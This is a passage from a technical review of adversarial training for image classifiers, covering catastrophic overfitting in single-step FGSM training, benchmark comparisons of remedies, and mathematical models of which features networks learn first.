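Wong and colleagues also used a solver that covers every permitted perturbation to check the robustness of small MNIST networks. At ε = 0.1, they proved 96.8% of test images robust after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

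### Detecting the collapse

A collapsed network fails under PGD even on its training images, so Wong and colleagues could detect the collapse by running five-step PGD on one training batch at the end of each epoch. They stopped training if accuracy on that batch had suddenly dropped. The check adds little computation, since the attack needs five gradient calculations and an epoch of single-step training needs about 780.

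Stopping early is only a partial fix. The two early-stopped networks in the table had about 71% clean accuracy, compared with 84% for the best single-step run, because training ended before they had finished learning.

The check also needs a strong enough attack. After the collapse in Pan's run, accuracy under three PGD steps of 2/255 rose to 86%, although ten-step PGD defeated the network. Even ten-step PGD can overestimate robustness. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) used it to choose checkpoints for more than 20 methods. For one of these, ELLE, average accuracy over three runs was 50.7% under ten-step PGD but 32.5% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points. One of the three networks probably had almost no real robustness, and the ten-step check missed it.

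### Why one gradient step stops being enough

FGSM finds the worst perturbation if the loss is linear within ε, meaning that the gradient is constant there. If the gradient changes along the way, a full step can overshoot.

Suppose changing one pixel value by t levels adds t(8 − t) to the loss. At t = 0 the slope is positive, so FGSM moves the full 8 levels, where the added loss is back to zero. PGD with steps of 2 reaches t = 4, where the added loss is 16, and stays there because the slope is zero. Single-step training would use only the image at t = 8, so it would not directly reduce the loss at t = 4.

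Collapsed networks behave much like this. *SORA* tested one with FGSM at many step sizes and found that accuracy dropped sharply at about 2/255 but was high at 6/255. Wong and colleagues found that PGD perturbations against a collapsed network more often ended between zero and the limit, while those against a robust network tended to lie near the limit.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close the loss is to linear by comparing gradients at two points:

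gradient alignment = average of cos( ∇ₓ ℓ(x), ∇ₓ ℓ(x + η) )

Here η is a random perturbation within ε. An alignment of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In their FGSM run, alignment was 0.85 before training and fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within the epoch when robust accuracy collapsed. Until then, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so the single step was finding nearly the worst perturbation.

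The early epochs look normal because a new network's random weights already make its loss nearly linear around each image. For a wide one-layer convolutional network, Andriushchenko and Flammarion proved that gradient alignment at the start of training is at least 0.5, however large ε is.

They also reproduced the collapse in a one-layer network with only four filters. One filter had turned into an edge detector that greatly amplifies small pixel noise, and setting it to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

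Experiments that keep the network locally linear give better evidence that lost linearity causes the collapse. GradAlign does this by adding a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. Networks trained this way did not collapse in runs of up to 200 epochs, or at ε as large as 32/255. However, the penalty requires differentiating through a gradient, which makes training about three times slower than with FGSM alone.

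### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps by making the training perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM moves almost every pixel value by exactly ε, while a random start also produces smaller changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing the perturbations in PGD training to the full +ε or −ε at every pixel. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential.

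Their explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter on average, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a shorter distance. A step of 10/255 from a random start produces a perturbation of about the same overall size as plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 and early stopping reached 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start and well above the 36.4% of plain FGSM at the full 8/255.

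The newer method in *SORA* also depends mainly on step size, although the paper stresses variety too. The method shortens the step when the gradients before and after it no longer agree. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, removing this adjustment lowered PGD accuracy from 45.6% to 17.2%. Removing the random variation in step size between pixels lowered it by only 0.2 points.

### What moves the point of collapse

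The epoch of collapse varies even at the same ε. At 8/255, plain FGSM training of an 18-layer network collapsed around epoch 13 in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), between epochs 19 and 21 in Pan's three runs, and around epoch 23 in Andriushchenko and Flammarion's.

Robust accuracy collapses earlier in training when ε is larger. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2023), the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet collapsed at epoch 15 with ε = 8/255 and at epoch 4 with ε = 16/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 for 30 epochs at each ε from 1/255 to 16/255. Plain FGSM worked up to 6/255. Adding a random start extended this to 9/255, but robust accuracy was zero at 10/255. Training with two-step PGD also collapsed, but only at larger ε than plain FGSM.

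With a random start, the step size can differ from ε and has a separate effect. Wong and colleagues kept ε at 8/255 and varied the step from 1/255 to 16/255. Robust accuracy rose with step size up to 10/255 and was zero above 11/255. The best step was therefore close to the sizes at which training failed, which makes the recommended setting risky when anything else changes.

When Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs instead of 30, using the recommended step size of 10/255 with step decay, robust accuracy collapsed. With a step size of 7/255 it did not, and the best checkpoint had 53.7% robust error. Because the schedule and the length of training both changed, the result doesn't show which of them caused the collapse.

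A 50-epoch run with a cyclic schedule and a maximum learning rate of 0.2 ended with a robust error of 53.2%, slightly lower than that of the best checkpoint from the 200-epoch run. The number of epochs had to be chosen carefully, as with cyclic schedules in PGD training.

Robust accuracy can collapse without a drop in the learning rate. *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* reports collapses at epochs 4 and 15, although its standard settings keep the rate at 0.1 until epoch 80. The paper also sets weight decay to zero to make the collapse reproducible, which suggests that weight decay offers some protection.

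Long training alone does not cause collapse either. *Make Some Noise* (2022) reports that N-FGSM, which starts from stronger random noise, did not collapse on Rice's long schedule.

Results on ImageNet are less consistent. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no collapse with plain FGSM at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, training with a random start collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, the opposite of the CIFAR-10 pattern. They lacked the resources to repeat the runs with several random seeds, so this reversal may be due to chance.

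### Recent explanations

Local linearity explains why the attack fails but not why training moves the network into a state where it fails. Pan compared collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust. Along a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while PGD accuracy fell by 69–77% of its starting value. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust region.

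Zhao and colleagues propose that FGSM perturbations contain a pattern specific to each category, and that the network learns to use this pattern to predict the correct category. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin's group had found in 2016. To test the idea, Zhao's group added a loss term that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its category. With this term, the ResNet-18 that had collapsed at ε = 16/255 finished training with 73.3% clean accuracy and 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD. Its AutoAttack accuracy was only 14.8%, so preventing the collapse did not make it very robust.

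The two accounts are compatible, because a network could drift towards using these patterns without any change in its training loss. Wei and colleagues add that a collapsed network has almost entirely lost the features that several categories share, but this may be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. *A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting* instead attributes the collapse to rapid growth in the mixed Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives of the loss.

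The collapse also has some warning signs. In Pan's runs, the directions of the FGSM and PGD perturbations began to diverge 200 to 300 batches before PGD accuracy fell. *SORA* tracks a similar signal with almost no extra computation by comparing two gradients that single-step training already calculates. In one run, the signal began to drop at batch 3,775, about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. Both warnings come within a single epoch, so a check at the end of each epoch can easily miss them.

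### How good single-step training has become

Pan and Yao compared the remedies by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 three times with each, for 100 epochs per run. LIET removes information about the label from the starting perturbation, and NuAT penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
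| Plain FGSM | 69.2 | 37.3 | 33 |
| FGSM with a random start | 77.7 | 43.1 | 32 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6 | 47.8 | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4 | 48.0 | 94 |
| LIET | 80.7 | 50.0 | 43 |
| NuAT | 81.0 | 50.1 | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4 | 44.3 | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.4 | 50.5 | 117 |

Plain FGSM scores above zero only because the benchmark keeps the best checkpoint. Pan and Yao conclude that single-step methods can match or surpass PGD training, but on CIFAR-10 they clearly surpass it only when PGD does not use weight averaging. The single-step methods all used averaging, so the last row is the fairer comparison. There, the best of them match PGD or fall slightly behind it, using less than half the compute. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) presents a method that needs less compute and changes the shape of the limit on the perturbation during training. With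 a noisy start and a penalty for inconsistent outputs, this method reached 49.6% in the same benchmark.

Pan's own method has the strongest single-step result, 50.45% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 over four runs. This matches PGD with averaging to within the variation between runs, and training took about 63 minutes. On CIFAR-100 the method reached 27.2%, compared with 26.9% for averaged PGD. It penalises differences between outputs on clean and attacked images, and resets the weights to their running average when PGD accuracy on validation images falls more than 8 points below its best.

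Most of that accuracy comes from the penalties. The reset acted in only one of the four CIFAR-10 runs and never on CIFAR-100. In that one run it was decisive, and its timing mattered. The run finished at 50.6% with a threshold of 8 points, but at 7.9% with a threshold of 10 points, which delayed the reset by one epoch. Four runs without a collapse are also weak evidence of safety, since Pan calculates that the true failure rate could still be as high as 53%.

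Success on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other data. On CIFAR-100, NuAT reached 14.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 21.4% for PGD without averaging. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM had 74.9% clean accuracy but only 1.9% under AutoAttack. The adaptive steps of *SORA* gave 84.9% clean accuracy and 35.5% under AutoAttack, with the same settings as on every other dataset.

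## Mathematical models of what is learned first

Mathematical models simplify the data and the network enough that researchers can calculate what training does. Most of the models here describe training in terms of robust and non-robust features, but they differ on which kind the network learns first.

### A linear example

The numbers in the following example are made up. Each input x belongs to one of two categories, y = +1 or y = −1, and has 101 independent, normally distributed features with unit variance. One strong feature has a mean of y, and a hundred weak ones each have a mean of 0.1y. The attacker may shift every feature by up to ε = 0.2. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w is its vector of weights.

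The worst attack shifts each feature by ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers y(w·x) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. With m for the vector of means, ‖w‖₂ for the ordinary length of w and Φ for the normal distribution function, the two accuracies are:

clean accuracy = Φ( w·m / ‖w‖₂ )

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·m − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂ )

Training starts with all weights at zero and uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−z)), where z = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁. The initial output is zero for every input, so the attack has no effect and the first step is the same as in clean training. This step makes each weight proportional to its feature's mean, for example 1 for the strong feature and 0.1 for each weak one. Then w·m = 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2, ‖w‖₂ = √2 and ‖w‖₁ = 11. Clean accuracy is Φ(2/√2) = 92%. The attack subtracts 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 from w·m, so robust accuracy is Φ(−0.2/√2)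 = 44%, less than the 50% from always predicting the same class.

From the second step on, the attack matters. The average change in a positive weight wⱼ is the learning rate times

(mⱼ − ε)·E[p] − wⱼ·E[p(1 − p)]

where p is the probability that the model gives to the wrong category under attack, and E is the average over inputs. For a weak feature, mⱼ − ε is 0.1 − 0.2, so both terms are negative and the weight shrinks. If it falls below zero, the attack switches direction and training pushes it back up. For the strong feature, mⱼ − ε is 0.8, so its weight settles at a positive value. The next table shows the accuracies as the weak weights shrink relative to the strong one.

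| Weak weights, relative to the first step | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.1 | 44.4 |
| 50% | 91.0 | 60.6 |
| 25% | 88.7 | 70.3 |
| 0% | 84.1 | 78.8 |

Deep networks do not usually lose clean accuracy in this way. In the 2020 CIFAR-10 log, clean accuracy was still rising after a hundred epochs. A deep network can build new features, while the linear model can only reweight the ones it has.

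A deep network also starts from random weights, so the attack can raise the loss from the first update. Deng, He and colleagues (2020) proved in *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* that PGD on a wide two-layer network with random weights quickly gets close to a local maximum of the loss if ε is small.

The final weights in the linear example are proportional to mⱼ − ε, or zero where that is negative. At ε = 0.05, the classifier keeps all its features and has 91% clean accuracy. For any ε between 0.1 and 1, it keeps only the strong feature, and above 1 it keeps no features, much as in Liu's theorem about constant classifiers. *Phase Transition from Clean Training to Adversarial Training* makes the related claim that adversarial training for linear regression behaves like clean training under weak attacks and changes sharply once the attack is strong enough.

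The example cannot explain why perturbation warm-up sometimes prevents training from failing. Its loss is convex with a single minimum, so training reaches the same final weights whether ε increases gradually or stays constant.

### Exact curves under ℓ2 attacks

An ℓ2 attack shrinks the weights without singling out the weak ones. Sabelli studied this case for linear models and proved that, as the number of input dimensions grows, the loss under attack follows a fixed curve that a system of differential equations describes. For least squares with normally distributed inputs centred on zero and no noise in the targets, the average gradient is

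g·(1 + cε‖w‖/σ) + w·(ε² + cεσ/‖w‖), with c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.8

Here g is the gradient without an attack and σ is the typical size of the clean error. The first part is a clean step with a larger learning rate. The second part pulls the weights towards zero, like weight decay whose strength changes during training.

The pull has a strength of about cεσ even when the weights are tiny, so it opposes learning most at the start, when the error σ is large, and it grows with ε. This fits the slow starts that Liu's group recorded at large ε. However, the model cannot overfit, because every update uses a new example.

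### Conflict between clean and adversarial gradients

In the linear example, clean training would raise the weak weights, while adversarial training lowers them. The clean and adversarial gradients are identical at zero weights. Just after the first small step, their cosine similarity is 0.71 at ε = 0.1, −0.11 at ε = 0.2 and −0.43 at ε = 0.3, so they partly oppose each other at the two larger values of ε.

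Xue, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, measured this conflict with a score:

conflict = ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cos(g_c, g_a))

where g_c is the clean gradient and g_a the adversarial one. They proved an upper bound on the score that grows with the square of ε. They then trained a logistic regression to tell the handwritten digits 1 and 2 apart, a case in which the worst attack has an exact formula. As ε rose from 0.05 to 0.3, the score grew almost quadratically, and clean and robust accuracy both fell. The group also measured a conflict when training ResNets on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

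The score is hard to interpret because it multiplies the angle between the two gradients by their sizes. It can be high because training has not converged, or low because only one of the two losses has converged. A stronger attack would lower robust accuracy even without conflict, so the fall in accuracy does not show that conflict is harmful.

A better test is to reduce the conflict between the clean and adversarial gradients and see whether accuracy improves. Xue's group added enough of the clean gradient to keep the combined update within a set angle of it, and used the clean gradient alone when the two gradients already agreed. They report a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than with a fixed mix of the two losses.

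Using a simplified model of a multi-step attack, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Clarifying the Behavior and the Difficulty of Adversarial Training*) also found that adversarial training gives examples with large gradients much more influence than ordinary training does, and makes the weights more likely to oscillate. This would help to explain why accuracy jumps from epoch to epoch at a high learning rate.

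### Li and Li's three stages

Linear models leave out memorisation. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2025) analyses a small nonlinear network that learns a real feature and then memorises its training examples.

Each of their inputs is a row of patches. One patch holds the signal, s·y·v, where v is a fixed direction, y the category (+1 or −1) and s the signal's strength. The others hold random noise at right angles to v. In a photograph of a cat, the signal might be the whiskers and the noise the background. The network is a two-layer convolutional network that applies the same weight vectors wᵣ to every patch Xⱼ. With the paper's simplifications, its output is

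f(X) = ½ Σᵣ Σⱼ (wᵣ·Xⱼ)^q

where q is an odd number, 3 in their simulation. The proof relies on several further assumptions:

- During training, the attacker can change only the signal patch, and only along v, which reduces the signal from s to s − ε.
- ε is just below s, so the attack removes almost all of the signal but never reverses it.
- The signal is stronger than the noise.
- The starting weights are small and random, and the learning rate is very small.
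- The loss is a weighted mix of clean and adversarial loss, and the clean part has some weight.

Training then goes through three stages:

1. **Learning the signal.** Let u be the largest overlap between any weight vector and v. Each update increases u by an amount proportional to s^q·u^(q−1), so with q = 3 a doubling of u makes it grow four times as fast. Growth continues until u is about 1/s, which is enough to classify clean inputs.
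2. **Stalling.** The network now classifies the clean examples correctly, so they contribute little to the gradient. It still fails on the attacked ones, but they contain so little signal that their push on u is proportional to (s − ε)^q, which is almost zero.
3. **Memorising the noise.** The network reduces the remaining loss by fitting the noise patches of each training example, which the attacker cannot change.

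Memorisation comes last because all N training examples share the signal, while only one example contains any given patch of noise. With the settings of Li and Li's simulation, their formulas imply that memorising the noise takes about 20 times as many updates as learning the signal, ignoring constant factors.

The final network is robust on its training examples because it has memorised their noise, but it classifies new clean inputs by their signal. An attack on a new input removes almost all of the signal and leaves unfamiliar noise, so the network's accuracy is no better than chance. A robust classifier exists, because the remaining signal still has the right sign, but training does not find it.

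In the simulation, a network trained on 20 examples reached 100% clean and robust accuracy on them. On new inputs, it had 98.5% clean and 17.5% robust accuracy. This confirms the memorisation. However, the simulation sets both s and ε to 10, so the attack can erase the signal and no classifier could exceed 50% robust accuracy. The simulation therefore can't show that training misses a robust solution.

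Li and Li also compared how large a network each kind of classifier needs. To memorise robustly, a network can use a clean classifier and override it within ε of each training example. For N examples with D input values each, this takes roughly N × D additional parameters. In the worst case, the number of parameters a truly robust classifier needs grows exponentially with D. Photographs are probably much easier than the worst case, since the best CIFAR-10 models have over 75% robust accuracy.

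Experiments on real images confirmed that larger networks memorise more. Making a Wide ResNet ten times as wide raised its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 training images from 64.2% to 99.6%.

The first stage requires the clean part of the loss, because attacked examples contain almost no signal and the fast early growth comes from the clean ones. The proof therefore doesn't cover plain PGD training, which has no clean part. The loss it uses is closer to that of TRADES. Dong's group trained with TRADES on randomly labelled images and saw clean accuracy rise first.

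*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) analyses a similar model in which the network learns the signal from attacked examples. The guaranteed growth of the signal is proportional to (s − ε)³, so it falls to an eighth if the attack removes half the signal, and to less than a hundredth if the attack removes 80%. This is another possible reason for slow starts at large ε.

### Feature purification

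In Li and Li's model, the network never becomes robust on new inputs. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, describe a case in which adversarial training succeeds. Each of their inputs combines only a few of d basic patterns. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained on clean inputs reaches nearly perfect clean accuracy but almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data.

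The weakness comes from small errors in what each hidden unit learns. A unit mainly learns one pattern, but gradient descent also adds a tiny amount of all the others. The paper calls these additions a dense mixture. A clean input contains few patterns, so it hardly activates the mixture. An attacker can add a little of every pattern at once, and the tiny effects add up. This perturbation affects the mixture about √d times as strongly as a clean input of the same size. If d were 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, √d would be about 55.

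Adversarial training removes the mixtures and keeps the main patterns. In this model it leads to nearly perfect robust accuracy, whereas linear classifiers and fixed-feature versions of the same network cannot become robust however they are trained. A ReLU unit can output zero for any input below a threshold, which lets it suppress the many small changes an attacker makes.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by comparing each unit's weights before and after adversarial training. If adversarial training only purifies features, the weights should stay similar. On AlexNet and ResNet-34, the cosine similarity between the cleanly trained and adversarially trained weights was typically about 0.8 or higher. The similarity of either set to the random starting weights was typically about 0.2 or lower. ResNet-34 had over 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy after clean training, and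 over 65% clean accuracy and over 42% robust accuracy after adversarial training. The theory predicts the gain in robustness but not such low clean accuracy.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) disputes the claim that adversarial training keeps a model's features. In its experiments, adversarially trained models systematically dropped non-robust features, as in the linear example. Training could do both in one network, purifying the features it can make robust and dropping the rest.

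### Why training may not learn a useful feature

Zhou and Pei (2025), in *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training*, argue that dense mixtures can also prevent a network from learning a feature at all. Each category in their model has two features. In their numerical example, 60% of images show both, 20% only the first and 20% only the second. The network has already learned the first feature. Learning the second would always reduce the clean error, but a newly learned feature still has a large dense mixture, which the attacker can also exploit.

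For this example, the next table gives the probability that the network assigns to wrong answers under attack. The last column gives a further calculation in which the second feature is as pure as the first.

| Images | Share | Before learning the second feature | Just after learning it | After purifying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 20% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Second feature only | 20% | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
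| Both features | 60% | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| All | 100% | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Learning the second feature would eventually lower the error from 0.58 to 0.46, but the error first rises to 0.73, so gradient steps may never reach the lower value. Training on clean images first avoids this barrier because the network learns both features before adversarial training starts. The size of the barrier depends on how impure a new feature is, and Zhou and Pei chose the level of impurity rather than measuring it.

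Zhou and Pei's training method starts from a cleanly trained network and uses a clean network's softened predictions as labels. A ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 reached 83.5% clean and 51.9% AutoAttack accuracy. Removing the clean start lowered clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD by only about one point each. Zhou and Pei's visualisations on CIFAR-10 showed that their method learned the most features, followed by TRADES, and that plain PGD training learned far fewer. This fits their argument, but the comparison does not separate the effect of the clean start from that of the softened labels.

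### Fixed and changing kernels

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) offers a way to study the order of learning in a real network. For two inputs x and x′, it is

Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. It measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output on x. In an infinitely wide network with a suitable start and a small learning rate, the kernel stays fixed, and training only reweights a fixed set of features. Each feature has a number λᵢ, its eigenvalue, and under squared loss the error along it shrinks in proportion to exp(−ηλᵢt) after time t at learning rate η. A feature with an eigenvalue a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long to learn.

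Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, calculated these features for MNIST and for the car and plane classes of CIFAR-10. They attacked each feature separately with FGSM. The features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, while many with smaller eigenvalues were useful but not robust. Clean training should therefore learn robust features first and non-robust ones later. This fits the fine-tuning run on clean images in which robust accuracy first rose and then fell. But Tsilivis and Kempe could not build a good robust classifier by keeping only the robust features.

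*Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar order for a different kind of robustness. In standard training, a network's first layers respond most consistently to blurred or noisy images early on and less consistently later. Freezing those layers early raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs from 39.2% to 42.5%. But a network that copes well with blur and noise can still fail against an attacker who searches for its weak points, because blur and noise are not chosen to fool it.

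In real networks the kernel changes during training. Loo, Hasani and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18s for 100 epochs at ε = 4/255 and calculated the kernel on 500 training images. The kernel came close to its final form within 30 epochs under both clean and adversarial training, but the two final kernels differed. At ε = 8/255, the adversarial kernel took longer to settle. When they switched from clean to attacked images at epoch 50, the kernel changed only slightly compared with the rapid change early in training. Clean training had apparently already made much of the necessary change to the kernel, which would explain why delayed adversarial training can catch up so quickly.

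Tsilivis and Kempe also found that the kernel settles early under adversarial training and gives more weight to its top features than it does under clean training. *Rethinking Adversarial Training with Neural Tangent Kernel* (2023) tracks the kernel through 200 epochs and reports that it can keep changing after the early stage.

Loo's group then froze the kernel, discarded the network's earlier predictions and trained again on the fixed features. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. Ordinary adversarial training reached 81.6% clean and 51.8% robust accuracy.

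| Frozen kernel | Retrained on clean images, clean / robust (%) | Retrained on attacked images, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 34.1 / 0.0 | 10.5 / 6.3 |
| After clean training | 85.1 / 41.4 | 84.9 / 76.2 |
| After adversarial training | 79.7 / 55.5 | 81.2 / 57.5 |

The untrained network's kernel was useless for adversarial training, so theories that assume the kernel stays fixed during training miss something essential. In a related result, Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022) proved in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* that networks whose weights stay close to their starting values remain vulnerable to attacks that take a single gradient step, even when they classify clean inputs well.

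The 76.2% is hard to believe because it is 24 points above ordinary adversarial training and uses features from a network that was not itself robust. Loo and colleagues measured it only with PGD, which they acknowledge was designed for ordinary networks and is unproven against these. Gradient masking could produce the same number, so the result needs to be tested with an attack that does not rely on gradients, such as Square Attack.

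### The models compared with the recorded curves

In the 2020 log, clean and robust accuracy had each made about 37% of their total gain after one epoch. The linear example and Li and Li's model instead predict high clean accuracy before any robustness. The log does not entirely rule this out, because a short clean-first period could end within a few dozen of the first epoch's 391 updates. Measuring both accuracies every few updates would show whether such a period exists.

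The kernel account fits the first ten epochs better. If the network learns robust features first, both accuracies should rise together, and the gap should widen as the network adds more fragile features. The share of correct answers that the attack overturned did rise, from 30% to 37%. However, the evidence that robust features are learned first comes from clean training, and adversarial training may follow a different order.

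Clean and robust accuracy both rose slowly between epochs 10 and 100. A settled kernel would explain this, since the network would only be reweighting features it already had. But Loo's kernels took up to 30 epochs to settle, and most of the gap between the two accuracies had opened by epoch 10. The gap therefore seems to open while the features are still changing, which fixed-feature models cannot describe.

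Most of these models use a constant learning rate, so they don't describe the sudden jump in clean and robust accuracy when the rate drops. Sabelli's equations allow a changing rate, but only for linear models.

Li and Li's third stage resembles the period after the jump, when robust accuracy rose on training images but fell on test images. Their very small learning rate also fits the finding that memorisation starts only after the rate drops. The minimax-game account attributes this to the trainer becoming too strong for the attacker. But robust test accuracy never rises in Li and Li's model, so the model does not reproduce its later fall.

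*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies very wide networks with a fixed kernel, and there robustness does peak during training. Stopping early gives the best achievable robustness, while training until the network fits its data perfectly can make the error under attack grow without limit. The fixed kernel makes these networks a poor model of a ResNet, and the analysis doesn't explain why a high learning rate prevents the fall in robustness after the peak.

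Of the accounts here, only that of Wei and colleagues covers both the rise and the fall of robust accuracy in a real network. They measured how much the network relies on the same features for different categories when it classifies attacked images. This overlap grew between epoch 70 and the best checkpoint at epoch 108, then shrank by epoch 200. They propose that a shared feature such as wheels helps to tell cars and trucks from animals but also raises the score for "truck" on every picture of a car, so once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further only by dropping such features. When they trained with softer labels from another network, the overlap hardly changed between the best and final checkpoints, and robust accuracy fell much less.
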